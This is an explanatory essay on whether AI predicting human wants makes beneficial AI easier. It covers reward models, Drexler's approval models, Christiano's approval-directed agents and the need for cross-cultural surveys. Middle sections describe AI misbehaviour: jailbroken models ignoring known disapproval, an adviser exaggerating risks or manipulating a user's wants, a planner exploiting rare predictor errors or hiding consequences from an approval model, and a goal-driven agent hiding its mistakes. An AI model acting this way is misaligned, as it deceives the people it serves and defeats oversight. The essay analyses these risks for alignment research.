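# Predicting What People Want: Whether Beneficial AI Needs a Survey of Human Wants Across Cultures

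## What does it mean to say that an AI can predict what people want?

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence act according to what people want or value. Some researchers argue that part of this task is easier than it once seemed. Modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up a good deal about what people like, ask for and object to. These researchers argue that if a system can predict what people want, developers have a better chance of turning it into beneficial AI, meaning AI whose actions serve the people they affect. K. Eric Drexler, for example, has proposed using approval models, which are trained to predict whether people would approve of an action or outcome.

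A prediction of what people want can be right under one meaning of "want" or "people" and badly wrong under another. Wanting something can mean asking for it, choosing it when the time comes, or still favouring it after a month's thought. "People" might mean one user, the population of Japan, or nearly everyone alive.

### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, it predicts the next token from the ones before it, where tokens are chunks of words. It produces a whole answer by repeating that step. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build such a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict tokens across a huge collection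 of documents. It can then continue a page of text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions and try to bring its answers into line with human preferences.

For post-training, most developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn more. Having people assign every reward would cost too much, and their scores would be inconsistent. So developers show people two outputs at a time and ask which is better, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and then train a second model, the reward model, to match those choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the reward model takes in a prompt and a response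 and outputs a single score.

Scores are usually converted into predicted choices with a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes no predicted choice. This is why, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level. If annotators compare two bad answers, the data show which one they preferred but not that they disliked both.

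In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. The InstructGPT team added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing too heavily for the score can produce answers that score well without being better.

A reward model therefore already predicts what people want in a narrow sense, because it predicts which of two answers the annotators would pick. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that a comparison leaves out the annotator's reason, the strength of the preference, and whether the annotator was thinking of personal taste or the public good. InstructGPT's annotators considered how helpful, honest and harmless each answer was, and those judgments were reduced to one number.

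Researchers can also make predictions without a reward model by describing a person in a prompt and asking a language model how that person would answer a question. They call the result a digital twin when they build it from one individual's real data.

### What "want" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. This leaves open how anyone else can find out what that person prefers. The possible answers can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A woman in her fifties asks an AI assistant whether to move her father, who is 84 and has fallen twice this winter, into a care home.

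When asked what she wants, she says he should stay in his own house. This is her stated preference, meaning what she says she would choose or favour. But she has not slept properly for a month, and if a place came free this afternoon she would take it. That choice would show her revealed preference, meaning what her choices suggest she favours. Psychologists call the difference between the two the attitude–behaviour gap, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that people's circumstances can force choices that do not match their values.

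It would be a mistake to treat the choice as the real want and dismiss the statement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that many different sets of aims fit the same behaviour equally well, which makes it hard to infer aims from behaviour. The daughter might sign the form because she trusts the home, cannot afford a carer, or is worn out. Behaviour also gives reliable information only about choices that people face. Few people choose a care home for a parent more than once or twice, so there is little behaviour to learn from.

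Suppose she now has a week off and visits the home. She finds out what it costs and learns that her father could go for a month's trial and keep his house. She would then choose the trial. This is her informed preference, what she would favour if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires full pertinent information, a calm mood, clear thinking and no errors of reasoning. Nobody is ever quite in that state, and the same entry warns that there is no easy way to work out what a person's ideal preferences would be. A researcher can check a predicted statement by asking the person and a predicted choice by watching what they do, but the best available check on a predicted informed preference is to give people the facts, let them think, and ask again.

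Approval is different again, because people can approve of an action that they would never take themselves. *Adaptations to the One-Child Policy*, a survey of Chinese young adults, has a neat illustration. Some 69% of them disagreed that sending parents to a nursing home went against filial piety, the duty of respect and care that children owe their parents. Yet 51% said that they definitely would not use one. Those two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have given both answers. (Seeing no breach of duty is weaker than approving, and the 51% is a forecast of their own behaviour, so this is a rough illustration only.)

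The neighbours' approval may also count. In the invented case, the daughter's relatives and friends would think the move shameful. Real families report this kind of pressure. *The Experiences of Healthcare Services and Ageing Among Older Turkish Immigrants*, an interview study in Norway, quotes a man who called nursing homes beautiful and more comfortable but preferred to stay out of them because his community would find living in one embarrassing. In *Aging in place or aging out of place?*, Pakistani family carers in Norway described looking after older relatives at home as a cultural and religious obligation.

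Underneath all this, the daughter cares that her father is safe and does not feel abandoned. This is a lasting value, and it would stay the same even if a better home opened nearby and her preference changed overnight, as it might. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws a similar distinction, treating values as what people really care about and preferences as resting on their current understanding of the options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a preference is at best a proxy for a value. Philosophers have built a wider criticism of preferences as an aim for AI on this point. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who use RLHF substitute preferences for values and borrow the justification from the economic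 theory of revealed preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent longer-term commitments, as a snapshot of the daughter's preferences this afternoon would.

Suppose the father would rather go, because he hates being a burden. An assistant that predicted his daughter perfectly, in every sense above, could still be wrong about what he wants. Knowing his age and circumstances would not be enough either. In *Promoting well-being in later life*, a study of older adults in Germany, a woman of 76 hoped and expected that her sons would move in and look after her. A woman of 84 wanted her family to put her in a nursing home immediately if she ever needed care, and had an advance directive. The same person can also give opposite answers for herself and for a relative. *Personal care expectations*, from Hong Kong, quotes a woman of 66 who accepted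 a nursing home for herself but refused one for her mother. These interview studies are too small to show how common any of these wants are, but they show that the invented family is plausible.

### Three claims about prediction

"AI can predict what people want" could mean any of three things. The individual claim is that an AI can predict what a particular person wants. The population claim is that an AI can predict how wants are distributed in a society, such as what share of Norwegians would choose a care home for a parent. The shared-want claim is that nearly everyone has certain wants in common and that an AI can identify them.

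An AI assistant with ten years of the daughter's messages, and similar records for each of its other customers, might predict what every one of them wants. But its customers could be richer and younger than the country as a whole, which would make its picture of the country wrong. Its success also wouldn't show that nearly everyone wants the same thing. With such records for the entire population, it could add up its predictions, but no developer has those records. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues more generally that accuracy about individuals does not establish coverage of a population, and that a model that matches a population may be no help with a particular user.

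They also give a small example of how an AI can predict a population's overall split correctly but be wrong about most of its members. Suppose a society consists of two equal-sized groups choosing between a care home and staying at home. In the first group 80% choose the care home, and in the second 20% do, so the society splits 50–50. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still predicts the 50–50 split. But anyone who used its group figures to guess a given person's choice would be right one time in five, much worse than tossing a coin. The even split also means that the society has no shared want on this question.

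Suppose nearly everyone wants a frail parent to be safe and free from pain, and an AI knows this. The shared-want claim is then true, and so are the other two claims on that one point, because the AI can also predict what almost any individual and any society wants. But the daughter asked about the home, and the AI might know nothing about whether she would choose it or how many people in her country would. So where people's wants differ, the shared-want claim can be true while the other two are false.

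People may also use the same word to ask for different things, which is easy to miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%. Some who asked for it meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted the AI to offer unpopular views.

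Evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another, and this happens most easily with the claim that an AI can predict what an individual wants. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins given each person's full data had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only demographic information, such as age and sex, reached 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant, and random answers reached 0.629. Nearly all of the twins' apparent skill at predicting individuals was therefore skill at predicting how people with similar demographics answer.

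Other results give more support to the claim about individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a digital twin scored 1.0 if it matched a person's answers as well as the person did two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, twins based on an interview scored 0.83, and 0.86 with survey answers added. Twins based on demographics alone scored 0.74, so the personal material clearly helped. On economic games, where participants make choices instead of giving opinions, the score was only 0.66. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the lower score is at least a hint that success with stated preferences may not carry over to choices. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which looked at personality questionnaires, found that many models stayed close to what is typical of people in general, and that low average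 error did not prove insight into the individual. The most convincing exception was GPT-4, a model from 2023, so newer systems may well do better.

### Disagreement, relativism and value pluralism

Talk of wants across cultures tends to confuse three largely unrelated ideas. One is disagreement, which is a fact about what people think. The daughter believes the move is right and her brother believes it is wrong, but this doesn't settle whether either of them is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that philosophers have invoked disagreement both against and in support of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Despite its name, "descriptive moral relativism" is also a claim about what people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the claim that moral disagreements between societies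 are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreements, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

Moral relativism proper holds that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a society or standpoint. For a relativist, "it is wrong to put a parent in a care home" could be true in one society and false in another, and no further fact would determine which society is right. Whether people ought to tolerate practices they disagree with is a separate question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers think relativism does not imply an answer to it.

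Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Monism, the opposite view, holds that there is a single ultimate value, such as happiness. The conflicts that pluralism describes can arise within one person, without any disagreement between people or cultures. The daughter can care about both her father's safety and his independence, and a pluralist will say that there may be no deeper value from which both derive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explicitly says that pluralism does not entail relativism, since a pluralist can think that safety and independence both matter everywhere. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, writes that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value.

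## Why would predicting what people want make beneficial AI easier?

Suppose an AI can predict what people want, in whichever sense its developers care about. That alone tells us little about how it will behave, since a con artist also needs to know what people want. The argument that leads from prediction to beneficial AI has four premises:

1. Records of human life hold ample evidence of what people approve of.
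2. Machine learning can turn those records into a predictor that also works on new cases.
3. Developers can build and test this predictor apart from any system that acts in the world.
4. A system that the predictor guides or checks will avoid much of what people would reject.

If all four hold, developers don't have to write people's wants down as rules, which is hard. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) recounts a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its warnings about advanced AI. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the middle of it, and a genie throws her out. The wisher could add that she must survive, but then she might survive with terrible burns. A good predictor of approval would rate both outcomes badly, even if nobody had thought of them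 beforehand.

### From Russell's remark to Drexler's approval models

The first premise draws heavily on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that AI systems will learn what people approve of by reading as well as by watching, because nearly all writing is "about people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". Russell made a similar point in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, where he recommended books, films and the web as evidence of "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

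Russell favoured inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn by watching. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward that the behaviour seems to aim at. In Russell's example, a household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that its owner values coffee in the morning. An essay published by Edge adds that a robot with an English owner would learn about tea, and that neither robot comes to want a hot drink itself. Each learns its part in a joint task that serves human values. Drexler also mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers study how a system can learn from a person's demonstrations and teaching as well as from observation.

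Reading has an advantage for rare decisions like the daughter's, because there is little behaviour to watch. Novels, advice columns and court records describe many moves into care homes, and often include what relatives and neighbours thought of them.

In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent could choose its actions by predicting how much a human would approve of them. *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, assistants and powerful computers, which the real Hugh may lack.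 Arthur is therefore predicting something close to an informed preference.

Christiano contrasted Arthur with an agent that pursues a fixed goal. If programmers give that agent a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the mistake. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur just does sloppy work, and people soon notice. The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best.

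Drexler proposed a separate component, an approval model, to predict what people would approve of. It would learn from news, history, fiction, law, philosophy, sitcoms and much else. Developers would then challenge the public to fool it with difficult cases, and train it further on the results. Other AI systems would consult it, including those that advise powerful people. It would give them starting assumptions, common-sense constraints, and defaults for what to do when nobody has told them what they prefer. Drexler didn't propose handing decisions over to the model.

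He also wrote that the criteria for approval may be relatively simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of alignment return. He expected approval models to reduce some of those problems substantially, including the one in the genie parable. But a model for broad use would have to account for how much people's preferences differ, and for people's disapproval of one another's preferences.

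### Is there enough evidence, and does it carry over to new cases?

Christiano himself gave a reason to doubt the first premise. He noted that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of. A library holds a lot of information about which falls break hips and very little about whether a particular daughter would approve of a bed rail. He considered this a typical problem in AI, with typical remedies. Developers have since found a good remedy, which is to build the reward model from a pre-trained language model. The reward model then starts with everything the language model has learned, as Stephen McAleese pointed out in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, and the scarce data about approval only has to supply the rest.

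The shortage is harder to fix where people have no experience at all. One participant in that discussion argued that the aims we would most want a superintelligence to have aren't everyday human values. They include corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people correct it, and soft optimisation, or not pushing any aim to extremes. The participant said the training data doesn't contain these values because humans don't have them. Another replied that people do write about these ideas, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". Both have a point, since a model can learn from text what corrigibility means, but there is hardly any record of people living alongside a superintelligence and approving or disapproving of what it did.

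The second premise looks much more plausible than it did when Drexler wrote. Christiano had imagined, as an easy case, a system that could answer questions in ordinary language. Its users would ask how good Hugh would judge an action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Anyone can now ask a language model that question. Barnett's essay is about how much this should change people's minds. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to treat value identification as a hard problem, meaning the problem of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

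When GPT-4 came out, it generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended, even when they had worded an instruction badly. Barnett judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least in text. He thinks an average person's judgment is a fair standard, because the genie parable only calls for judgments an ordinary person would make.

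Barnett seems to be right about everyday questions, but some new cases are less familiar than others. A question about a care home may never have been asked in quite those words, yet it resembles thousands of others. A machine's plan to reorganise a whole country's care of the elderly is new in a more serious way, and nobody can collect people's verdicts on a thousand such plans beforehand. One of Barnett's readers similarly asked how well a model's knowledge would carry over to situations unlike its training. This is close to Drexler's distinction between self-driving cars and tasks with broad effects.

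### Can developers keep the predictor separate?

Drexler's reason for the third premise is that a predictive model isn't an agent. It only takes in a description and puts out an estimate, so developers can test it for as long as they like before connecting it to anything. A system that can modify its own standard of approval might end up with one that is easier to meet. Keeping the approval model separate from the system also avoids this problem.

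Christiano considered whether Arthur might end up with goals anyway. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and he might run one because it serves the goal of predicting well. Christiano answered that Arthur could also choose his calculations by predicting which ones Hugh would approve of. This can't go on forever, since predicting approval itself requires calculation, and at the lowest level the machine just executes instructions that a programmer wrote. He still thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could work without goals inside it.

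A more practical difficulty is that the same model in an ordinary chatbot both predicts what people would approve of and acts on their requests, even though developers use a separate reward model in training. Anyone who tests the chatbot's knowledge by asking it questions is relying on it to answer honestly. Barnett acknowledges that an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, so he puts great weight on GPT-4 giving its judgments openly, where people can inspect them. The third premise therefore describes something developers could do, but it isn't automatically true of the systems they sell.

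### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The fourth premise has caused the most argument, because a system can know what people want and still do something else. MIRI's researchers put it as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Here, a system cares about people's wants if its knowledge of them governs what it does, whether or not it has feelings.

Barnett separates the problem of specifying an aim from the problem of getting a system to pursue it. He claims that MIRI had considered both hard and that the first now looks easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about what people want. Hypothetically, developers could ask a future model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the value function for another system.

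Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said the hard part was always shaping what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human wants matters because developers have to get something very complicated into the system's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single yes or no. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and that he had said so in the essay.

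Another participant restated the disagreement in a way that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. Human values may be complicated, but the instruction that points to them can now be simple, because a short piece of code can tell a system to ask GPT what is good. Someone objected that a short piece of code can also tell a system to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger would lack context and be too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model inside the system would have neither problem. They are right that the model would be a far better adviser, but that doesn't explain why the system would follow its advice.

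One participant asked what evidence would distinguish a model that merely predicts human preferences from one that has adopted them, and suggested that if developers can steer a model's behaviour, this is real evidence about its motives. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about our preferences and their own guardrails, and that the issue was whether powerful AIs would care robustly. They would have to avoid also caring about other things, such as the accuracy of their predictions. Their concern would have to generalise correctly, without becoming a mere pursuit of human approval, and survive much stronger optimisation, for example when a model runs for a long time as an agent.

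Kovarik said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that nobody could jailbreak, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its guardrails, usually with a clever prompt. Whether a model can be jailbroken is a better test than a quiz on ethics, because the prompt doesn't erase what the model has learned about human disapproval. A successful jailbreak therefore shows that a model can have this information and still not act on it. Barnett's evidence, from conversations with GPT-4 in 2023, supports the second premise much more than the fourth.

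Drexler's design partly avoids the dispute. If a separate approval model can veto plans, the system that makes them doesn't need to care what people want, just as an inspector can stop building work even if the builder doesn't care about fire safety. But a great deal then depends on the approval model, and a capable planner can give it an enormous number of plans to judge.

### Optimisation finds the predictor's mistakes

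A predictor of what people want can be right about almost every plan and still lead a planner to choose a terrible one. Suppose that for one plan in 10,000, it gives a top score to something people would hate. If a planner considers *n* plans, the chance that at least one of them is such a mistake is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. For ten plans that is about 0.1%. For 10,000 plans it is 63%, and for 100,000 it is more than 99.99%. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so once it has come across such a mistake, it will probably choose it. The same predictor would be right on 99.99% of randomly selected test cases, so its developers would probably be very happy with it.

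Small errors do much less harm. Suppose each plan's score is its true level of approval plus a random error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Measured in standard deviations of true approval, the highest-scoring of ten plans scores about 2.2 on average, and its true approval averages about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. So people still gain from a wider search, though only half as much as the scores suggest. The danger comes mainly from rare, large errors, which ordinary testing is worst at finding.

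Christiano saw a version of this problem, in which Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximised his ratings might find and take that action. Christiano's remedy was again to apply approval to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, since Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots. This should prevent deliberate exploitation, but the planner in the example above finds a mistake without looking for one, because it considers so many plans.

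Drexler's public challenges would uncover some of the large errors. He also suggested that a model could predict people's concerns more reliably than their approval. If it predicts that people would be concerned about a plan, but can predict whether they would approve only with low confidence, the system should consult a human. That seems sensible, although it won't catch mistakes in high-confidence predictions.

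Even perfect knowledge of which option people prefer isn't enough when the outcome is uncertain. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and going the long way round has 0.01, so Arthur accepts a 1% chance of disaster to save a little time. Hugh can prevent this by rating actions according to what is at stake. If he rates a collapse 0, the long way round 0.995 and a safe crossing 1, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur goes round. It therefore matters that annotators comparing two answers don't record how strongly they prefer one.

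### The predictor judges only the consequences it is given

Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. Suppose an assistant recommends a care home near the father's old street, and the approval model correctly predicts that the daughter will like the idea. If the home is about to lose its only night nurse and the assistant lacks that information, the father will still be worse off.

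Drexler concluded that approval models could effectively assess the consequences a system predicts and intends, including those of a misguided or perverse plan, but could miss the ones nobody foresaw. They might help a little even with those, because a model of what people approve of also contains information about what they consider important, which a planner could use to decide which side effects to look into. The daughter, for example, would care about night staffing but probably not about the colour of the curtains.

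This limit also matters when the approval model is used as an inspector. If the planner writes the descriptions that the model assesses, a planner that isn't aiming for what people want can leave out the night nurse. Developers would need an independent way to work out what a plan will do.

### Changing what people want

A system can change what people want, although the argument so far has treated wants as fixed. If developers reward a system for accurate predictions, it can improve its score by learning more about people or by making them more predictable. An assistant that suggests the same two care homes to every family will soon predict their choices very well, but the families may be no better off.

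Drexler describes a closely related problem with advice. If developers optimise an AI adviser to produce results, it needs people to accept its advice, so it has a reason to distort the costs and risks. Suppose the month's trial at the care home would be worth 10 to the family if they tried it and nothing if they didn't. An honest description persuades the daughter half the time, so its expected value is 5. Exaggerating the danger of another fall persuades her 90% of the time, which raises the expected value to 9. Drexler proposes scoring the advice by how good the result would be if she accepted it. The honest and exaggerated versions then both score 10, and the adviser gains nothing by frightening her. He warns that competition may undermine this solution, because the market can reward whichever adviser is most appealing.

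His solution works for her decision but may not work for her wants. If "worth 10" means that the daughter will approve of the result afterwards, an adviser could earn its 10 either by finding a good home or by sending her reassuring messages for a month until she approves of a bad one. Christiano believed that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments, because Arthur simply takes the action with the highest predicted rating. But Christiano noted in passing that Hugh's future actions depend on what Arthur does now.

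Some influence helps people rather than manipulating them. When the daughter learned that a trial month was possible, she wanted something different, and she was better off for knowing. Even thinking can change what a person wants. Christiano worried that a predicted Hugh who had thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation. He preferred to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. Predictive accuracy doesn't distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, because a system can predict a manipulated person just as well as an informed one.

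### Whose approval?

All four premises could be true of a system that predicts the approval of only some of the people it affects. Suppose developers use ample records to build a nearly perfect predictor of what most Norwegians approve of, including in new cases. They test it separately and thoroughly on Norwegians, then connect it to an assistant that follows its predictions and so avoids what most Norwegians would reject. The assistant might still recommend a nursing home to a Pakistani family in Oslo who feel bound to look after their grandmother themselves.

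No premise rules out a model that predicts wants well in one society and badly in another. Written records come disproportionately from people who write and publish, and Russell's medals and prison sentences reflect the judgment of whoever hands them out. The second premise requires success on new cases, but a new question about the same population counts as a new case. Researchers have to measure whether a predictor also works in another society, and a test can only cover people whose answers are in its answer key. If everyone who takes part in Drexler's public challenge comes from a few rich countries, the model can pass every test and still be badly wrong about the rest of the world.

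In Christiano's proposal, Hugh is the person whose approval counts. That may be fine when the AI, Arthur, is choosing Hugh's chess moves, but it is less satisfactory when Hugh is a developer in California and Arthur is advising families in Lahore. Barnett compares GPT-4 to "an average human", which leaves open which humans to average over and what to do when they disagree.

Russell called differences in human values "an intrinsic problem" in the Quanta interview. He suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but admitted that this could be difficult. His example of a machine going wrong was a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. Almost any family would be horrified, so it hardly matters whose approval the robot has learned to predict. It matters a great deal in the care home case, and doing nothing doesn't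 avoid the problem there, because it leaves the father in the house where he has already fallen twice.

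## When does the claim need survey evidence from many cultures?

An assistant that serves one family in Oslo needs evidence about what that family wants, and a survey of people in Zimbabwe wouldn't help much. A company that sells the same assistant in 90 countries needs more evidence, and so does a researcher who thinks that nearly everyone wants the same few things. The amount they need depends on which of the three claims they are making.

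### What would show that each claim is true?

To test the individual claim for the daughter, developers would have the AI predict her answer, ask her, and compare the two. After enough of her decisions, they would know how well the AI predicts her, without learning anything about anyone else. But developers usually claim that their assistant can predict what its users want, so the people in the test have to resemble the users. If the users live in 90 countries, the test needs people from those countries. It also has to compare predictions with answers person by person, because national percentages can't show whether the AI was right about any particular person.

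The population claim needs evidence from a representative sample of the population it covers. If an AI predicts what share of Norwegians would choose a care home, the prediction only needs checking against a sample that represents Norway. Wu and Bodhwani point out that researchers have to estimate the true split from human observations, so the figure used to check the AI is itself a little uncertain. When people are evenly split, a simple random sample of 1,200 will usually give an estimate within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Anyone who claims the same accuracy for Norway, Pakistan and Japan needs three such samples, because success in two countries may reveal little about the third.

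Only the shared-want claim needs survey evidence from many cultures, because it is about nearly everyone. Suppose surveys cover countries with 15% of the world's people, and 95% of the people in those countries want a certain thing. If we knew nothing about the rest of the world, the share of people worldwide who want it could be anywhere from 14% to 99%. Interviewing ten times as many people in the same countries would barely narrow that range. One good survey in a populous country where most people don't want the thing would seriously weaken the claim.

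Medicine and ordinary experience already give us excellent reasons to think that people everywhere want to avoid severe pain, so a questionnaire would add little. Surveys matter more when a want might depend on religion, custom or income, but people from one culture have trouble judging which wants those are. For example, many Norwegians may see a care home as a practical matter of staffing and cost, while the Pakistani carers in Norway saw looking after their parents at home as a religious obligation.

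Even a perfect survey would show only that people share the want. To show that an AI can identify it, researchers would have to record the AI's predictions before it had access to the survey results, then compare them with those results.

### Why not just ask the user?

For a great many everyday requests, surveys are unnecessary because an AI that can hold a conversation can ask people what they want. The daughter's own answer is better evidence of what she wants than any guess based on her age and nationality. Someone who wants a letter in a more formal style can say so, and if the AI guesses wrong, they only have to send one extra message.

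But the assistant has to start helping before it has asked what the user wants, and it can't ask about everything. When the daughter types "my father has fallen again, what should I do?", it has to decide whether to mention care homes, whether to suggest her brother's spare room, and whether to bring up her own exhaustion. If it asked about each of these, she would have to answer a series of questions before getting any help. The assistant would also need a default for which questions to ask. Developers choose defaults for millions of people, so they need to know what different kinds of people would want when they haven't said.

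Asking the user also leaves out people who are affected but aren't users. In the invented case, these include the father, the brother, the care home's staff and the next family on its waiting list. The daughter can pass on some of her father's views, though she was wrong about him. She doesn't know who the family on the waiting list is, so she can't tell the app what they think.

Large decisions that people make once and can't easily reverse also need survey evidence. Suppose a ministry uses an AI to plan thirty years of care for the elderly, including how many homes to build and how much to pay relatives who look after a parent. The preferences of the official using the AI shouldn't settle the matter. The ministry should ask a fair sample of the people affected, which means running a survey. That survey should be national for a national plan, but a decision that affects most of the world,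 such as what aims to give a very powerful AI, calls for evidence from most of the world.

### A good score on the wrong people

Developers can honestly report high test accuracy for a predictor that does much worse for the people the system will affect, if the test sample has a different mix of people. Suppose the predictor is right 85% of the time for the kind of people who make up most of the sample, and 60% of the time for everyone else. If the first kind make up 90% of the sample, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5%. If they make up only 15% of the people the system will affect, the same predictor's accuracy for those people is 0.15 × 85 + 0.85 × 60, or about 64%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right 50% of the time, so the predictor has lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

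A bigger test with the same mix of people would only make the developers more confident in the 82.5%. Breaking down the results by kind of person would be more useful. In a sample of 1,000, the predictor would be right about roughly 60 of the 100 people of the second kind, a shortfall far too large to be bad luck. If the developers knew the true proportions, they could then reweight the results and work out the 64% before release. If the sample had only 20 such people, a score of 12 out of 20 would be consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 40% to about 80%. If it had none, the developers would have no results for that group to reweight.

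Accuracy may also vary widely within "everyone else", since 60% could be the average of 75% in one country and 45% in another. But if the real figures were 85% and 83%, an unrepresentative sample would hardly matter. So the case for testing in many cultures depends on how much accuracy varies between them, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### Whom does each source of evidence leave out?

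Written text favours people who write and publish, contains little in languages with few books and websites, and over-represents whatever people argue about. If a family looks after a grandmother at home for ten years without a quarrel, there is no court case, no letter to an advice column and probably no novel about it.

Observed behaviour leaves out people who never had the choice. In a district with no care homes, nobody moves into one, and the records look the same whether people there would hate the idea or welcome it. A company's data show which defaults its customers change, but leave out people who never signed up and those who left because the defaults annoyed them.

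Asking people directly can fill some of these gaps, but researchers often ask whoever is easiest to reach. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. One of the best known, PRISM, includes people from 75 countries, but over 40% of its participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom. A later one, Community Alignment, covers five countries. The PLURAL team recruited people to judge the team's own models through Prolific, an online panel. Prolific had enough participants in India, Brazil and Japan but too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the team left those two countries out.

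Representative surveys do much better. In the World Values Survey, researchers in many countries ask national samples largely the same questions, mostly face to face. Its 2017–2022 round, combined with its European counterpart, has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. That is fewer than half of the world's countries, and the data leave out people who refuse to take part and cover only the questions that were asked. A survey can also cover many countries without being representative. GLOBE, a study of culture in 62 societies, questioned more than 17,300 people, all middle managers.

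### How far off is a prediction?

To compare a model's predictions with a country's answers, researchers need a measure of the distance between two sets of percentages. The easiest to understand is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual percentages for each possible answer, ignoring minus signs. Suppose 60% of a country would keep a frail parent at home and 40% would choose a care home, and a model predicts 80% and 20%. Each figure is off by 20 points, so the distance is half of 40, or 20 points. This means 20 of every 100 simulated people would have to change their answer to make the prediction right.

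In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that swaps the two halves of a society, the distance is zero for the society as a whole but 60 points for each half.

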